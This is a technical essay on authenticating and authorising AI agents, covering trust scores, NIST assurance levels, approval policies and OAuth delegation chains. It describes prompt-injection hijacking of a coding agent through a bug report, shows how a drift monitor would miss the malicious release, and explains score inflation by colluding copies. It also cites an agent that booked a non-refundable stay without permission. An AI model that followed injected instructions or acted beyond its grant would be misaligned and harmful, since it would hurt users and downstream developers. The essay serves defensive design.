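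In AgentMesh, an agent can reach the top tier with hardly any proof of identity. Every agent must have a human sponsor, but the only compulsory check on the sponsor's email address is that it contains an "@". AgentMesh recommends but does not require verifying the sponsor before an agent rises above the middle tier, and attestation before registration is optional. A new agent starts with a score of 500 and by default gains five points for each positive signal. If nothing lowered its score in the meantime, 80 signals would raise it to 900, and AgentMesh would call it a "verified partner". The 50 copies that rate one another's small jobs could earn that title too. AgentMesh can cap the score of an agent that another agent creates, but an operator can avoid this cap by registering all 50 directly.

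An agent with strong proof of identity can also end up with a low score. By default, AgentMesh deducts two points from an agent's score for every hour since its last positive signal. An agent with a hardware key and a score of 900 would fall to 300 after 300 hours without one, or twelve and a half days. Soon afterwards the default rule would revoke its credentials, even though nobody had reason to doubt its identity.

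The score also needs to be verified. When two AgentMesh agents introduce themselves, the reply includes a trust score that the specification describes as self-reported, and the score is checked against a central registry only if one is available. If a lookup fails, AgentMesh returns a score of 500. Microsoft lists this behavior under the heading "Fail Closed", although 500 is the default threshold for permitting an action.

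A sudden change in behaviour may be a sign that somebody has taken over a well-scored agent. AgentMesh looks for one by comparing the agent's last hour with its last 30 days:

D = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of recent actions of a given type, q is that type's usual share, and the sum runs over all types. A value of D above 0.5 triggers an alert. Suppose instance 17 normally takes 100 actions an hour, one of them a release. In the hour when it obeys the bug report, it publishes two. The share of releases rises from 1% to 2%, and D is about 0.004. To trigger an alert, the malicious release would have to be a type of action the agent had rarely or never taken before, but publishing is this agent's job.

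## Matching the required proof to the action

Publishing is part of instance 17's job, but so is reading documentation, and the package registry has little reason to demand the same proof for both. The case for setting the requirement by the action has three premises:

1. Some actions can do more harm than others.
2. Weaker proof leaves a greater chance that the request comes from the wrong actor, meaning anyone other than the instance the company authorised.
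3. Stronger proof costs more.

If all three hold, the required proof should rise with the possible harm. The benefit of a stronger check is the possible loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance of a wrong actor, so it grows with the loss. The effort of running the check stays about the same whatever the agent is asking to do.

The first premise is hardly in doubt, but a service can't always detect the harm in a request. A request to publish a package that a dozen people use looks the same as a request to publish one that a million machines install. Harm can also build up across requests that are each harmless alone. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to see the combined answer.

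The second premise holds only for proofs of the same claim, but attestation and a witness establish different facts. So in the calculation and policy below, "witnessed" means having a witness in addition to attestation, with both tied to the same key.

The third premise is the weakest, because another attestation quote costs very little once a company has paid for TEEs and a verifier. But if every request must carry a quote, each one takes longer, discloses facts about the agent and its user, and fails when an honest agent can't pass the check or the verifier is down.

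### How NIST chooses levels for people

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) turn much the same argument into a procedure for people who use government services online. The guidelines set three levels of assurance each for identity checks, logins and federation, in which a service accepts another organisation's word that a user has logged in. At the second login level, people need more than one factor, such as a password and a phone, and at the third the login must also resist phishing.

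NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* gives five steps for choosing levels, which federal agencies must follow for all their online services:

1. **Define the service.** The agency lists its groups of users, what each group can do, and everyone whom a failure could hurt. For a package registry, that would include the customers of a developer who installs a bad release, though they may never have heard of the registry.
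2. **Assess the impact.** For each group, the agency considers what an intruder with that group's permissions could do, and rates the harm low, moderate or high.
3. **Select initial levels.** A higher impact leads to a higher level.
4. **Tailor them.** The agency examines the harm that the checks themselves could do, for example to privacy or to legitimate users who fail them or give up. It can then change the level or substitute other safeguards, and must record its reasons.
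5. **Keep evaluating.** The agency tracks figures such as confirmed fraud, abandoned applications and calls to the help desk.

NIST describes, for example, a tax service used by citizens who check their own returns, preparers who file for clients, and administrators who assign privileges. Someone impersonating an administrator could do far more damage than someone impersonating a citizen, so the agency assesses each group separately. A service's three levels can also differ from one another. A service with little at stake could use the lowest level for checking identity but the second level for logins, because it displays personal information.

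NIST wrote these guidelines for human beings. In the introduction, NIST limits the word "person" to natural persons and says that the guidelines don't explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication, or access to programming interfaces on somebody's behalf. A registry can still borrow the questions:

| What NIST grades for a person | Closest question about instance 17 | What changes |
|---|---|---|
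| Whether the applicant has the real-life identity they claim | Which company runs this instance, and for whom? | The instance has no identity outside its operator's records |
| Whether the person logging in is the one who registered | Is this the process whose key the registry knows? | Somebody can copy a process along with its key |
| Whether a service can rely on another organisation's report of a login | Can the registry rely on the platform's certificate or the verifier's result? | Very little |

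None of the three assesses what a user does after logging in, so the scheme has no equivalent of a witness. The impact assessment also concerns an intruder who gets in by posing as a member of a group, whereas a hijacked instance is already a legitimate member.

Groups are also a poor fit for coding agents, because one agent may read, edit and publish within a few minutes. The registry would do better to set an assurance level for each action. NIST allows something similar, since an agency can divide a service so that its less sensitive functions need less assurance.

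### NIST's work on agents

Booth and colleagues list SP 800-63-4 among the guidelines that the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, will apply to agents, so the centre will have to deal with this gap. In their concept paper, which was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, they mostly ask questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how an operator can keep an agent's permissions to a minimum when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and whether those permissions can change when the agent gains a new tool. They propose no scale of proof and no minimum level of proof for any action.

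According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), most responses to the paper came with dozens of pages of attachments. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST told a conference that respondents disagreed over whether agents need an evolution of existing standards or a revolution, and that more of them favoured evolution. The NCCoE decided early on to study agents that deal with consumers as well as those inside businesses, which widens the scope set out in February. It has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis instead of in fixed comment periods.

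*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that organisations should apply them according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use, and involve people when the stakes rise, which is the gating argument in outline. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and plans a practice guide.

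### An example with invented numbers

Let the chance of a wrong actor be 2% for asserted identity, 0.2% for attested and 0.05% for witnessed. The checks cost nothing, $0.01 and $0.10 respectively. If p is the chance of a wrong actor, L the loss that such an actor would cause and c the price of the check, the expected cost of a request is

pL + c

| Possible loss | Asserted | Attested | Witnessed | Cheapest |
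|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.002 | $0.010 | $0.100 | Asserted |
| $10 | $0.20 | $0.03 | $0.105 | Attested |
| $1,000 | $20.00 | $2.01 | $0.60 | Witnessed |
| $10,000 | $200.00 | $20.01 | $5.10 | Witnessed |

Asserted and attested identity cost the same when

0.02L = 0.002L + 0.01

which gives L ≈ $0.56. Attested and witnessed identity cost the same when

0.002L + 0.01 = 0.0005L + 0.10

which gives L = $60. The registry should therefore accept a stated name for losses below about 56 cents, require attestation from there up to $60, and require a witness above that.

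Which proof a registry should require depends on whose losses it counts. A malicious release might cost the registry $50 in staff time and the developers who install it $10,000. A registry that counts only its own $50 would choose attestation, at 11 cents a request, over a witness at 12.5 cents, but it should choose the witness if it counts everyone's losses. NIST's first step helps prevent an agency from counting only its own losses by requiring it to list outsiders who could be hurt.

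### When nobody knows the probabilities

One objection is that the calculation makes a guess look precise, because no registry operator knows whether 0.2% of its attested requests come from the wrong actor.

The exact thresholds aren't reliable. If all three probabilities were ten times higher, the thresholds would fall to about $0.06 and $6, and if they were ten times lower, the thresholds would rise to $5.56 and $600. But across that whole range, an action that could cost $10,000 needs a witness, and one that could cost a cent needs only a name. Mistakes near a threshold are also cheap. For a $100 action, the witness is the better choice under the original probabilities. If the true probabilities are ten times lower, attestation would have been better, but the registry has wasted only 7.5 cents per request.

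Attackers make the calculation harder because they choose their targets. An estimated 2% chance that a request comes from the wrong actor might be about right for requests to read documentation but far too low for releases of a popular package. This strengthens the case for requiring more proof where more is at stake, but it also means the registry can't measure the rate on harmless requests and apply it to dangerous ones.

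Failures can also happen together. If a paper shows how to forge quotes from one make of chip, as TEE.fail did, the chance of a wrong actor jumps for every machine that uses that chip. An average of 0.2% over several years might consist of almost no fraud and then one very bad week. The registry can limit the damage by capping the number of releases it accepts per hour, whatever proof comes with them.

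NIST's procedure mostly avoids the problem by basing the initial level on impact, without requiring a probability. A registry could do the same, then adjust the levels using its records of fraud, failed checks and appeals. That seems more honest than inventing percentages. The calculation is still useful for showing why the levels should rise and for finding requirements that are far out of proportion.

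### Proof sets a ceiling on authority

So far, the only danger has been the wrong actor. Now add a 1% chance, the same at every level, that the right agent is following an attacker's instructions. The expected cost becomes

(p + 0.01)L + c

Hijacking adds 0.01L to the expected cost of every option, so the thresholds stay at $0.56 and $60. For a $10,000 action, this adds $100 in expected loss. The total expected cost is then $300.00 with asserted identity, $120.01 with attested identity and $105.10 with witnessed identity, and hijacking accounts for about 95% of the last figure. Moving from attestation to a witness saves about $15, while halving the chance of hijacking would save $50.

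A witness such as AEGIS might reduce the 1% for some actions, but not for a malicious upload that the task profile permits.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Biometric Update's *Indicio* cites internal chats, obtained by Reuters, in which Meta employees testing the company's Muse agent complained that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission. Meta called the problems in the chats isolated incidents. Even the strongest proof of the agent's identity would not have prevented the booking.

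Proof of identity should therefore set a ceiling on what an agent may do, and the permission itself should come from somebody entitled to give it. An action goes ahead only if it is in both of two sets:

permitted actions = actions granted ∩ actions open at this level of proof

Ganesan builds this into the service's checks in the Agent Authenticator design. The mandate must permit the action, and the assurance level must meet both the mandate's minimum and the service's own. If a maintainer signs a mandate that accepts AL1 but the registry requires AL2 for publishing, instance 17 needs AL2. If instance 18 has a key at AL3 but a mandate only to run tests, it can't publish.

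The two sets can also come from different places. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software made a request is very little help in deciding whether to allow it, and that an agent can show its authority for an action without revealing who granted it. According to Biometric Update, the World Bank recommends that every grant specify who gave it, for whom and to which agent, as well as the permitted acts, their limits and how long the grant lasts. A service with this information can refuse an expired grant without checking anything else about the agent.

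### A policy for the 50 agents

The company's agents use a registry, a code host and a payment service, among others. A joint policy for them might look like this, with invented time and spending limits:

| Action | Minimum proof | Freshness | Step-up | If a check is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read public packages | Asserted name | No limit | None | Allow |
| Read private code | Attested identity, with a separate key for each instance | Certificate less than an hour old | Approval for a repository outside the task | Refuse new repositories |
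| Edit code on a branch | The same | The same | Approval for changes to the release scripts | Save the edits locally and upload them later |
| Spend money | The same | A new signature for each payment | Approval above $50, for anything non-refundable, and once the fleet has spent $500 in a day | Refuse |
| Publish a release | Witnessed identity | A new quote and a witness record for this upload | Approval of the exact file every time | Hold the release in a queue |
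| Change permissions or keys | A person's own login; agents can only propose changes | A new login | Approval by a second person | Refuse additions, but let an administrator remove access |

All the rows except the first and last also require a grant that covers the action.

Editing needs less proof than publishing because the company can undo a bad edit before anyone else downloads it. Editing the release scripts is an exception, since an attacker who can change them may be able to alter a file after the maintainer has approved it.

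The fleet needs a daily spending limit because the limit on a single payment is easy to avoid. If each of the 50 instances made one payment of $49, the fleet would spend $2,450 without any payment reaching the $50 limit. Reading could need a similar daily limit, because an instance fixing a bug may open one private repository but probably wouldn't open all of them in an hour.

The strictest rule applies to changing permissions because a change can expand what an instance may do in every later action. If instance 17 could give itself the right to publish without approval, the rule in the publishing row would have no effect. An attacker could also halt the fleet by removing access, but the company can restore access afterwards. An administrator may need to remove a key during an outage, perhaps because whoever stole it caused the outage.

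In the last column, the agent can do less when a check is unavailable. The registry never accepts weaker proof for the same action, because an attacker could then get an easier rule by disabling the verifier. Queuing delays an ordinary release by a few hours. A maintainer could publish an urgent security fix personally, using the login they would use if there were no agents.

### Step-up and approval fatigue

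Several rows call for step-up, which means requiring stronger proof or a person's approval before a more consequential action. In Ganesan's design, the daemon that holds the agent's key detects such an action and sends a summary of it to the approver's device. The approver signs with a passkey, and the signature covers a hash of the data describing that request, including the service's challenge, so nobody can reuse it for another file or a second upload. The procedure is the same whether the agent runs on the approver's laptop or in a data centre.

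MacGuire's xChk is a working version of the idea. The agent proposes an action, and the system checks that it is within the agent's scope, then notifies a group of possible approvers. If one of them approves with a passkey, the agent receives a short-lived permission to retry the action.

Dominic Forrest of iProov, which has released approval software that checks for a live face, doubts that a passkey is enough. In Biometric Update's account of his talk, he argues that a service that receives only a passkey or password can't tell whether a person or the agent gave the approval. That worry is reasonable if the agent can operate the device that stores the passkey, but weaker if the passkey is on a separate phone that requires a fingerprint. A live-face check shows that somebody was present, but not that they read the summary.

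Approval is one of the few measures here that can reduce losses from hijacking. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of hijacked requests and spends $5 worth of time on each review. If 1% of requests are hijacked, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.8% of the amount at stake, so it pays for itself when that amount is above $625. For a $10,000 release, the review prevents $80 of expected loss. If the reviewer habitually clicks "allow" and catches only 10% of hijacked requests, the review prevents $10.

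NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns of that habit. NIST compares it to attacks in which someone who has stolen a password sends the victim one login prompt after another until the victim accepts. Even without an attacker, an agent that keeps asking for access can train its user to click accept. NIST also warns that agents may use requests for help to ask people for their passwords, which would let the agents impersonate them.

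The obvious remedy is fewer prompts. If each of the 50 instances made 200 tool calls a day and asked about every one, the company's staff would face 10,000 prompts a day. Under the policy above, ordinary reading and editing produce none, and a fleet that publishes five releases a day produces five prompts for publishing. NIST also mentions "flight plans", which let a person approve a set of actions in advance. These suit routine work, but someone who approves a plan at 9 a.m. can't take account of a bug report the agent reads at 2 p.m., so the maintainer should still approve the file itself just before publication.

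### Airlines and retailers

Some consumer businesses have set rules for whole agents rather than for particular actions. Speakers at a November 2026 webinar described three examples, according to Biometric Update. United Airlines said on 11 November that it would block unauthorised third-party agents, after seeing exposed personal information, unintended purchases, account changes and misuse of its frequent-flyer programme. Amazon had recently cut off agents it considered unauthorised. Delta lets agents make bookings through customers' authenticated accounts, but holds the customers responsible for overseeing and authorising the transactions. The webinar's host, Indicio, sells identity credentials for agents, so it had a commercial reason to present these approaches as inadequate.

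A ban like United's is easiest to enforce against agents that identify themselves. NIST's August post says that businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a person when a customer has shared a password with the agent. The ban may therefore miss some agents that pose as customers.

Delta's rule moves much of the loss to the customer without making a wrong booking any less likely. Because the airline then bears less of the loss, it has less reason to pay for better checks.

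In Indicio's hypothetical example, Sarah gives her household AI agent her frequent-flyer login so it can watch fares. One night the agent spends 120,000 of her miles on a booking, and the airline can't tell whether Sarah, her husband or a hijacker asked for it. Indicio concludes that agents need verifiable identity, tied to a credential from a government or bank.

But much of the trouble came from giving the agent a login that could spend miles when it only had to watch fares. If the airline had offered permission only to read fares, the redemption would have failed no matter who asked for it. When Sarah does want the agent to spend her miles, the airline can ask her to approve that booking on her phone. The airline would still need to confirm that the approval came from the account holder, but it could use the passkey she registered. It wouldn't need to see her passport until she travels.

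### Operators without special hardware

A registry that requires TEEs for every release could exclude a volunteer who maintains a popular package on an old laptop. At the hourly prices in Jin and colleagues' experiment, running an enclave machine continuously for 30 days would cost about $138, compared with $7.50 for an ordinary one. That difference is trivial for a company with 50 agents but not for an unpaid maintainer.

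The calculation above omits the cost of this exclusion. If requiring attestation turns away a fifth of legitimate requests, and each was worth $2, the requirement costs about 40 cents more per request. The loss at which attestation becomes worthwhile then rises from $0.56 to about $23. A registry should therefore be slower to demand special hardware for minor actions than it would be if it considered only its own expenses.

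For publishing, the possible loss is usually far above $23, so lowering the standard isn't a good solution either. Requiring AL2 would exclude far fewer people than requiring AL3, because a developer's laptop can usually reach AL2 in Ganesan's design.

NIST's guidelines let an agency replace a required safeguard with a compensating control, a different measure that addresses the same risk. The agency must explain why the substitute is comparable and what risk remains. The registry could let a maintainer with only a software key publish if they approve the file with a passkey and the release waits 48 hours before becoming the default download. The delay gives other people time to notice malware, but it also holds up legitimate fixes.

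In another NIST example, an organisation's applicants can't prove their identity online because they lack fast internet. The organisation could send staff to check documents at a community centre. Similarly, a registry could pay for a shared, attested build service and let volunteers use it for free, though many small projects would then depend on one service.

### Tracking people through their agents

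An identifier that helps a registry find a misbehaving agent can also help other services track a person. Flanagan describes a person whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays below a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services can link the agent's requests, they may be able to work out all of this, which is much more than a list of the airline websites the person visited would reveal.

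Part of the remedy is technical. Ganesan's design creates a separate key for each service, so two services can't match an agent by its key. xChk likewise gives each website a different identifier for the same user. Indicio proposes that people disclose only the facts a task requires, and that their agents use connections that different businesses can't link. These measures protect less if the agent also sends a name, an unusual hardware description or a passport number. A witness that sees all of an agent's traffic can assemble the profile by itself.

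The policy can help by requiring less evidence. The registry needs evidence that the company authorised instance 17 to publish this package, but not the name of the employee who typed the request. It needs no evidence from an instance that only reads public packages. SP 800-63-4 similarly allows people to have anonymous or pseudonymous accounts wherever a service doesn't need confidence in their real-life identity.

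Unlinkable keys make it harder for services to warn each other about a bad instance. If the registry catches instance 17 sending malware, it can block the key it knows, but it can't tell the code host which key to block there. Only the company, or whoever issued the credentials, can connect the two keys. That is probably acceptable for a coding fleet, since the company is easy to contact. It is harder to accept for an anonymous agent that opens accounts at a hundred shops, because each shop would have to discover the problem for itself.

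### Dependence on a few issuers

A registry that accepts credentials from only one issuer gives that issuer a say in who can publish. Trevor Butterworth of Indicio sees a related problem with central lists of approved agents, according to Biometric Update. A central list gives an airline one place to switch off a rogue agent, but the company that runs the list sees every booking and can charge for each check, and the agents stop working whenever it fails. Indicio proposes that businesses share decentralised lists of trusted issuers instead, though someone still has to decide which issuers belong on each list.

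Accepting more than one issuer reduces this dependence but gives an attacker more issuers to break into. The table below assumes that each issuer is unavailable 0.1% of the time, that each has a 0.1% chance each year of a break-in that lets an attacker forge its credentials, and that these failures are independent. Both figures are invented.

| The registry requires | Time without a usable issuer, per year | Chance that an attacker can forge enough proof, per year |
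|---|---|---|
| One particular issuer | 8.8 hours | 0.1% |
| Either of two issuers | 32 seconds | 0.2% |
| Both of two issuers | 17.5 hours | 0.0001% |

Two issuers that rent servers from the same cloud provider may fail together, so the real benefits would be smaller. Accepting either issuer suits most packages, because an outage would otherwise delay many harmless releases and the second issuer adds little risk. For the few packages that millions of machines install automatically, the registry could require both, even though queues would be longer.

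## Carrying proof through delegation

The policy for the 50 agents assumes that the instance with permission makes the request itself. But instance 17 might start a subagent to upload the package, or ask another company's agent to do it. The registry then receives a request from an agent it may never have dealt with, acting on permission from somebody else. Each handover of authority is called a hop, and the parties, in order, form a delegation chain.

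### Acting as another agent or for it

Instance 17 could give its subagent, 17a, a copy of its key. Requests from either would then carry valid signatures from instance 17, and the registry couldn't distinguish between them. The same can happen by accident if both run in one container, because the SPIRE daemon may give either of them the certificate.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls it impersonation when one program passes for another in this way. The document, an IETF Proposed Standard from 2020, describes how a program can trade one token for another at an authorisation server. Impersonation here needn't be an attack, since the server may knowingly issue a token that lets one program pass for another, perhaps for a single use. In delegation, by contrast, the second agent keeps its own identity and the token shows whom it acts for.

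South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, because an agent that looks exactly like its user leaves it unclear who is accountable. His white paper is not a standard.

To get a delegated token for 17a, the requester sends the server two tokens. The subject token is the one instance 17 already has, which names the maintainer as the subject and instance 17 as the actor. The actor token identifies 17a. The server might return a token with these contents:

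```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "package-registry",
  "exp": 1791400000,
  "scope": "upload:2.3.1",
  "sub": "maintainer",
  "act": {
    "sub": "subagent-17a",
    "act": { "sub": "instance-17" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field names the person whose authority the agent is using. The outer `act` field names the current actor, 17a, and the nested one names the agent that acted before it. The other fields give the issuer, the intended recipient, the expiry time and the permission. Without the `act` fields, the request to the registry would appear to come from the maintainer herself.

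Jones and colleagues require the recipient to base its decision on the top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. If the registry has blocked instance 17 after a malicious release, it can't refuse 17a under this rule just because instance 17 appears in the nested field. The registry has to block 17a as well, or persuade the company to stop issuing tokens to 17's subagents.

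*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, lets a service consider earlier agents in the delegation chain under its local policy, but warns that this generally gives less assurance. It also warns against identifying an agent by its OAuth client ID, which a whole fleet of agents may share.

### Authority may only narrow

An agent must never pass on more authority than it has:

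A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁

Here A₁ is what the maintainer allows instance 17 to do, A₂ is what 17 passes to 17a, and A₃ is what 17a passes to the next agent. If the maintainer lets instance 17 publish one package for a day, 17 might let 17a upload version 2.3.1 within the next ten minutes. Without this rule, an agent could escape its limits by starting a subagent. For example, instance 23, which may only write tests, could start a subagent with permission to publish.

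The next agent may already have authority of its own. Suppose 17a sends the package to a distribution company, whose agent uploads packages for hundreds of customers. When handling 17a's request, that agent should use only the permission that came with the request. Otherwise 17a could get the agent to publish a different customer's package.

RFC 8693 suggests limiting a token's scope and lifetime, but leaves the decision to the authorisation server. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, an individual IETF draft (Singla, 2026), forbids giving a child agent any capability its parent lacks. Ganesan's mandates have the same restriction and can't lower the minimum assurance level. Otsuka and colleagues agree that each hop must narrow the permitted actions, but found no deployed standard for verifying a multi-hop chain.

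The sample token shows what 17a may do now, but it also omits the limits that applied to instance 17, so the registry can't check whether the authority narrowed. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also an individual draft, proposes adding a record of the limits at each hop.

Delegation can allow too much in total even when each chain narrows permissions correctly. Ten subagents that each receive instance 17's $50 limit can spend $500 together. McGuinness allows one line of delegation per token, so the subagents would have ten separate tokens, none of which refers to the others. To keep their combined spending within $50, either the issuer has to divide the limit among them or the payment service has to keep a running total for the group.

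### The weakest necessary link

A chain's assurance can't exceed that of its weakest necessary link, because an attacker who can fake one such link doesn't have to break the others. If the agents in a chain have levels AL2, AL0 and AL3, the chain is AL0 at best.

It may be worse, since every extra hop adds another chance of failure. Take the chain from the maintainer to instance 17, then to 17a, and then to the distribution company's agent, which uploads the package. Suppose each of the three hops independently has a 0.2% chance of a wrong actor, the invented figure for attested identity in the earlier cost example. The chance of at least one wrong actor is

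1 − 0.998³ ≈ 0.6%

In 10,000 releases, that is about 60 with a wrong actor somewhere in the chain, compared with 20 for a single hop.

The next table compares this chain with one whose first hop has only asserted identity, using the earlier rate of 2%. It also shows what happens if perfect hardware removes all risk from the last hop.

| First hop | Second hop | Last hop | At least one wrong actor |
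|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0% | 2.2% |

In the weaker chain, perfecting the last hop would lower the risk only from 2.4% to 2.2%, while attesting the first hop would lower it to 0.6%.

Failures at different hops may not be independent. If the same server authenticates all three agents, one break-in could compromise every hop. With a 0.2% risk at each hop, the chance that at least one is compromised lies between 0.2% and 0.6%, depending on how often the failures coincide.

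A link is necessary if the registry's conclusion depends on it. A subagent that corrects the spelling in the release notes but can't change the package isn't necessary to the claim that the maintainer approved the package. The maintainer can also bypass the chain by approving the exact file with her passkey. If the registry checks that approval itself, it no longer depends on three agents to report her wishes accurately.

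### A trusted agent with an untrusted instruction

Suppose the distribution company's agent runs in a TEE. Somebody posing as 17a sends the agent a malicious file and asks it to publish it for the maintainer. The agent accepts the claimed identity and uploads the file. The agent's attestation quote is valid, but it provides no evidence of who sent the instruction.

The TEE would help more if the measured code rejected every instruction without a valid grant. The registry could then use the quote to check that the agent's build does this. But the code would still accept a signature from anyone who had stolen 17a's key.

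The instruction can also come from the real instance 17 after a bug report has hijacked it, and every signature in the chain may then be genuine. At the invented hijacking rate used earlier, 1% per agent, a chain of three agents has about a 3% chance of containing at least one hijacked agent (1 − 0.99³). Singla's protocol does not cover preventing prompt injection and can only shorten the attacker's access by revoking the agent.

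The chain may omit whoever caused a problem. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), another individual draft, adds an agent to the chain only when it acts towards a later hop. If instance 18 falsely tells instance 17 that the tests have passed, 18 has influenced the release without receiving any authority to pass on, so the chain doesn't include it. The chain also omits whoever wrote the bug report. A witness that records messages between agents might fill these gaps.

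### Checking the chain without the last agent's word

The last agent can't alter the chain in its token, because the issuer has signed it. A registry that receives a delegated token can check it as follows:

1. Verify the signature, and decide whether this issuer is entitled to name these agents.
2. Check that the token is meant for this registry, hasn't expired and permits this upload.
3. Make the presenter prove that it holds the key tied to the token. (The sample above omits the field that identifies this key.)
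4. Check that this agent may act for this maintainer. If the registry checks only the maintainer's rights, a malicious agent can use them by presenting a token that names her.
5. Verify any separate evidence about earlier agents, if the registry's policy depends on them.

In an ordinary RFC 8693 token, the names of earlier actors in the delegation chain depend on the latest issuer's signature. A dishonest or compromised issuer could therefore add instance 17 to a chain that the instance had never joined.

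*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) uses a signed receipt to record which issuer added each agent. Its companion draft, *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026), has each agent sign a statement that it took part and name the service for which it authorised a token. Prasad and colleagues also have agents sign each hop in the stronger versions of their scheme, but the authorisation server keeps those signatures and the token contains only a signed commitment to them.

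| Document | Status | Evidence about earlier agents | What the registry still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 (Jones and colleagues) | Proposed Standard | Their names | The latest issuer |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Individual draft, due to expire 1 November 2026 | Their names and the naming system each belongs to | The latest issuer |
| Actor receipts (McGuinness) | Author's working draft, due to expire 29 October 2026 | A signature from the issuer that added each agent | Each of those issuers |
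| Hop proofs (McGuinness) | Individual draft, due to expire 5 January 2027 | A signature from each agent covered | The source of each agent's public key |
| Actor chains, stronger versions (Prasad and colleagues) | Individual draft, due to expire 17 December 2026 | An issuer's signed commitment to the agents' signatures | The issuers that checked and kept the signatures |
| Delegation chain (Liu and colleagues) | Individual draft, due to expire 8 December 2026 | The limits that applied at each hop | The issuers that signed the records |

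Hop proofs give the registry the most direct evidence, but they work only if the registry requires them. Otherwise, an issuer can invent an agent, leave out the proof, and still have its token accepted. The proofs also cover a token's destination rather than the action, so instance 17's proof could show that it agreed to a token for the registry, but not that it agreed to upload this file.

The registry also needs a reliable source of public keys for every agent whose proof it checks. That is a lot of keys if 50 instances each start several short-lived subagents. The company could publish them all, but it could then also make up a subagent and publish a key for it.

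### Expiry and revocation

Suppose the company's server gives 17a a one-hour token at 13:59, and the maintainer withdraws instance 17's permission at 14:00. The server can refuse to issue more tokens, but 17a's token may keep working until 14:59. At 14:58, 17a exchanges it at the distribution company's server, which has no record of the withdrawal. That server gives its own agent a new one-hour token, valid until 15:58.

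RFC 8693 allows this because an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. The RFC also allows the server to issue a refresh token, which the agent can use to get further access after the original token expires. To prevent the extra hour in the example, the distribution company's server should make the new token expire no later than 14:59, when the old one does.

McGuinness recommends shorter lifetimes for delegated tokens, plus a live check with the issuer before sensitive actions. The check helps only if that issuer knows about the withdrawal. If the registry asks at 15:10, the distribution company may say that the token is valid. The company therefore also has to send notice of the withdrawal down the chain. Ganesan's design uses OpenID Shared Signals for such messages.

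Singla chooses how to check for revocation according to the risk. For less sensitive operations, the recipient consults a revocation list with a 15-minute update deadline. For sensitive ones, it queries the agent registry every time and refuses the request if it can't get an answer. Singla also lets a principal revoke only part of an agent's grant, so the maintainer could withdraw instance 17's permission to publish without stopping its other work.

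If an agent restarts and a new process with a new identifier replaces 17a, McGuinness requires somebody to renew the grant for the new identifier. Tokens issued to the old one remain valid until they expire. He prefers identifiers that stay the same when keys change. This suits a permanent service, but subagents that run for only a few minutes need frequent new grants.

### When the chain crosses organisations

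The registry has to decide whether the distribution company's server may speak for another company's agents. It could rely on a contract, a list of approved issuers or a federation whose members vouch for one another. McGuinness's profile supports these arrangements but doesn't provide any of them.

The maintainer's name may also change at the boundary. The distribution company might know the maintainer as "customer 4471" and put that name in its token. The profile permits this translation if the issuer knows that both names refer to the same person, but it gives the registry no independent way to confirm that they do.

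Three drafts from the IETF's OAuth working group cover parts of the problem, and all were still in progress when McGuinness cited them in April 2026. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* carries the subject's identity from one organisation to another. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* lets a company's login system issue a grant that another organisation's server can accept, but does not specify how that server should check an agent's right to act for the user. *Transaction Tokens* defines short-lived tokens, which McGuinness uses for calls among a company's internal services.

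Assurance levels are harder to translate than names. Tier 1 is the strongest identity check in Hood's AGTP, but in Singla's protocol it covers the least sensitive operations and has the lightest checks. A registry that treats the two as equivalent could accept a weak credential as a strong one. Chain length can also be misread, because the first agent has depth 1 in McGuinness's profile and depth 0 in Singla's protocol. A depth limit of 2 therefore allows two agents under McGuinness's profile and three under Singla's protocol.

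Jiang and colleagues propose a common format for recording whether a credential passed, who checked it, when, and how long the result stays fresh. They leave open how to make assurance levels comparable. Until there is an agreed method, the registry could keep a translation table for each issuer and treat any unlisted level as the registry's lowest.

Offline checks also become less useful as the chain grows, because the registry could miss recent revocations by each added issuer. If the registry instead requires live checks with three issuers, and each is independently down 0.1% of the time (the invented figure used earlier), at least one will be unavailable for about 26 hours a year. Under Jiang and colleagues' rules, a result that is no longer fresh counts as undetermined, and a high-risk request with any undetermined result can't be allowed by default, so a release would have to wait.

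A full chain can also reveal information the companies want to keep private, such as their suppliers, internal tools and where they use AI agents. Prasad and colleagues let an issuer disclose the whole chain, a selected part or only the current agent. Their examples include full disclosure for an emergency change to critical infrastructure, and disclosure of only the current agent in a bank's payment system. McGuinness advises an issuer to refuse a request if privacy rules would force it to hide an agent that matters to the recipient's decision. If a registry has blocked instance 17 but the chain shows only the distribution company's agent, the registry can't check the chain for that instance and has to rely on the issuer to enforce the block.
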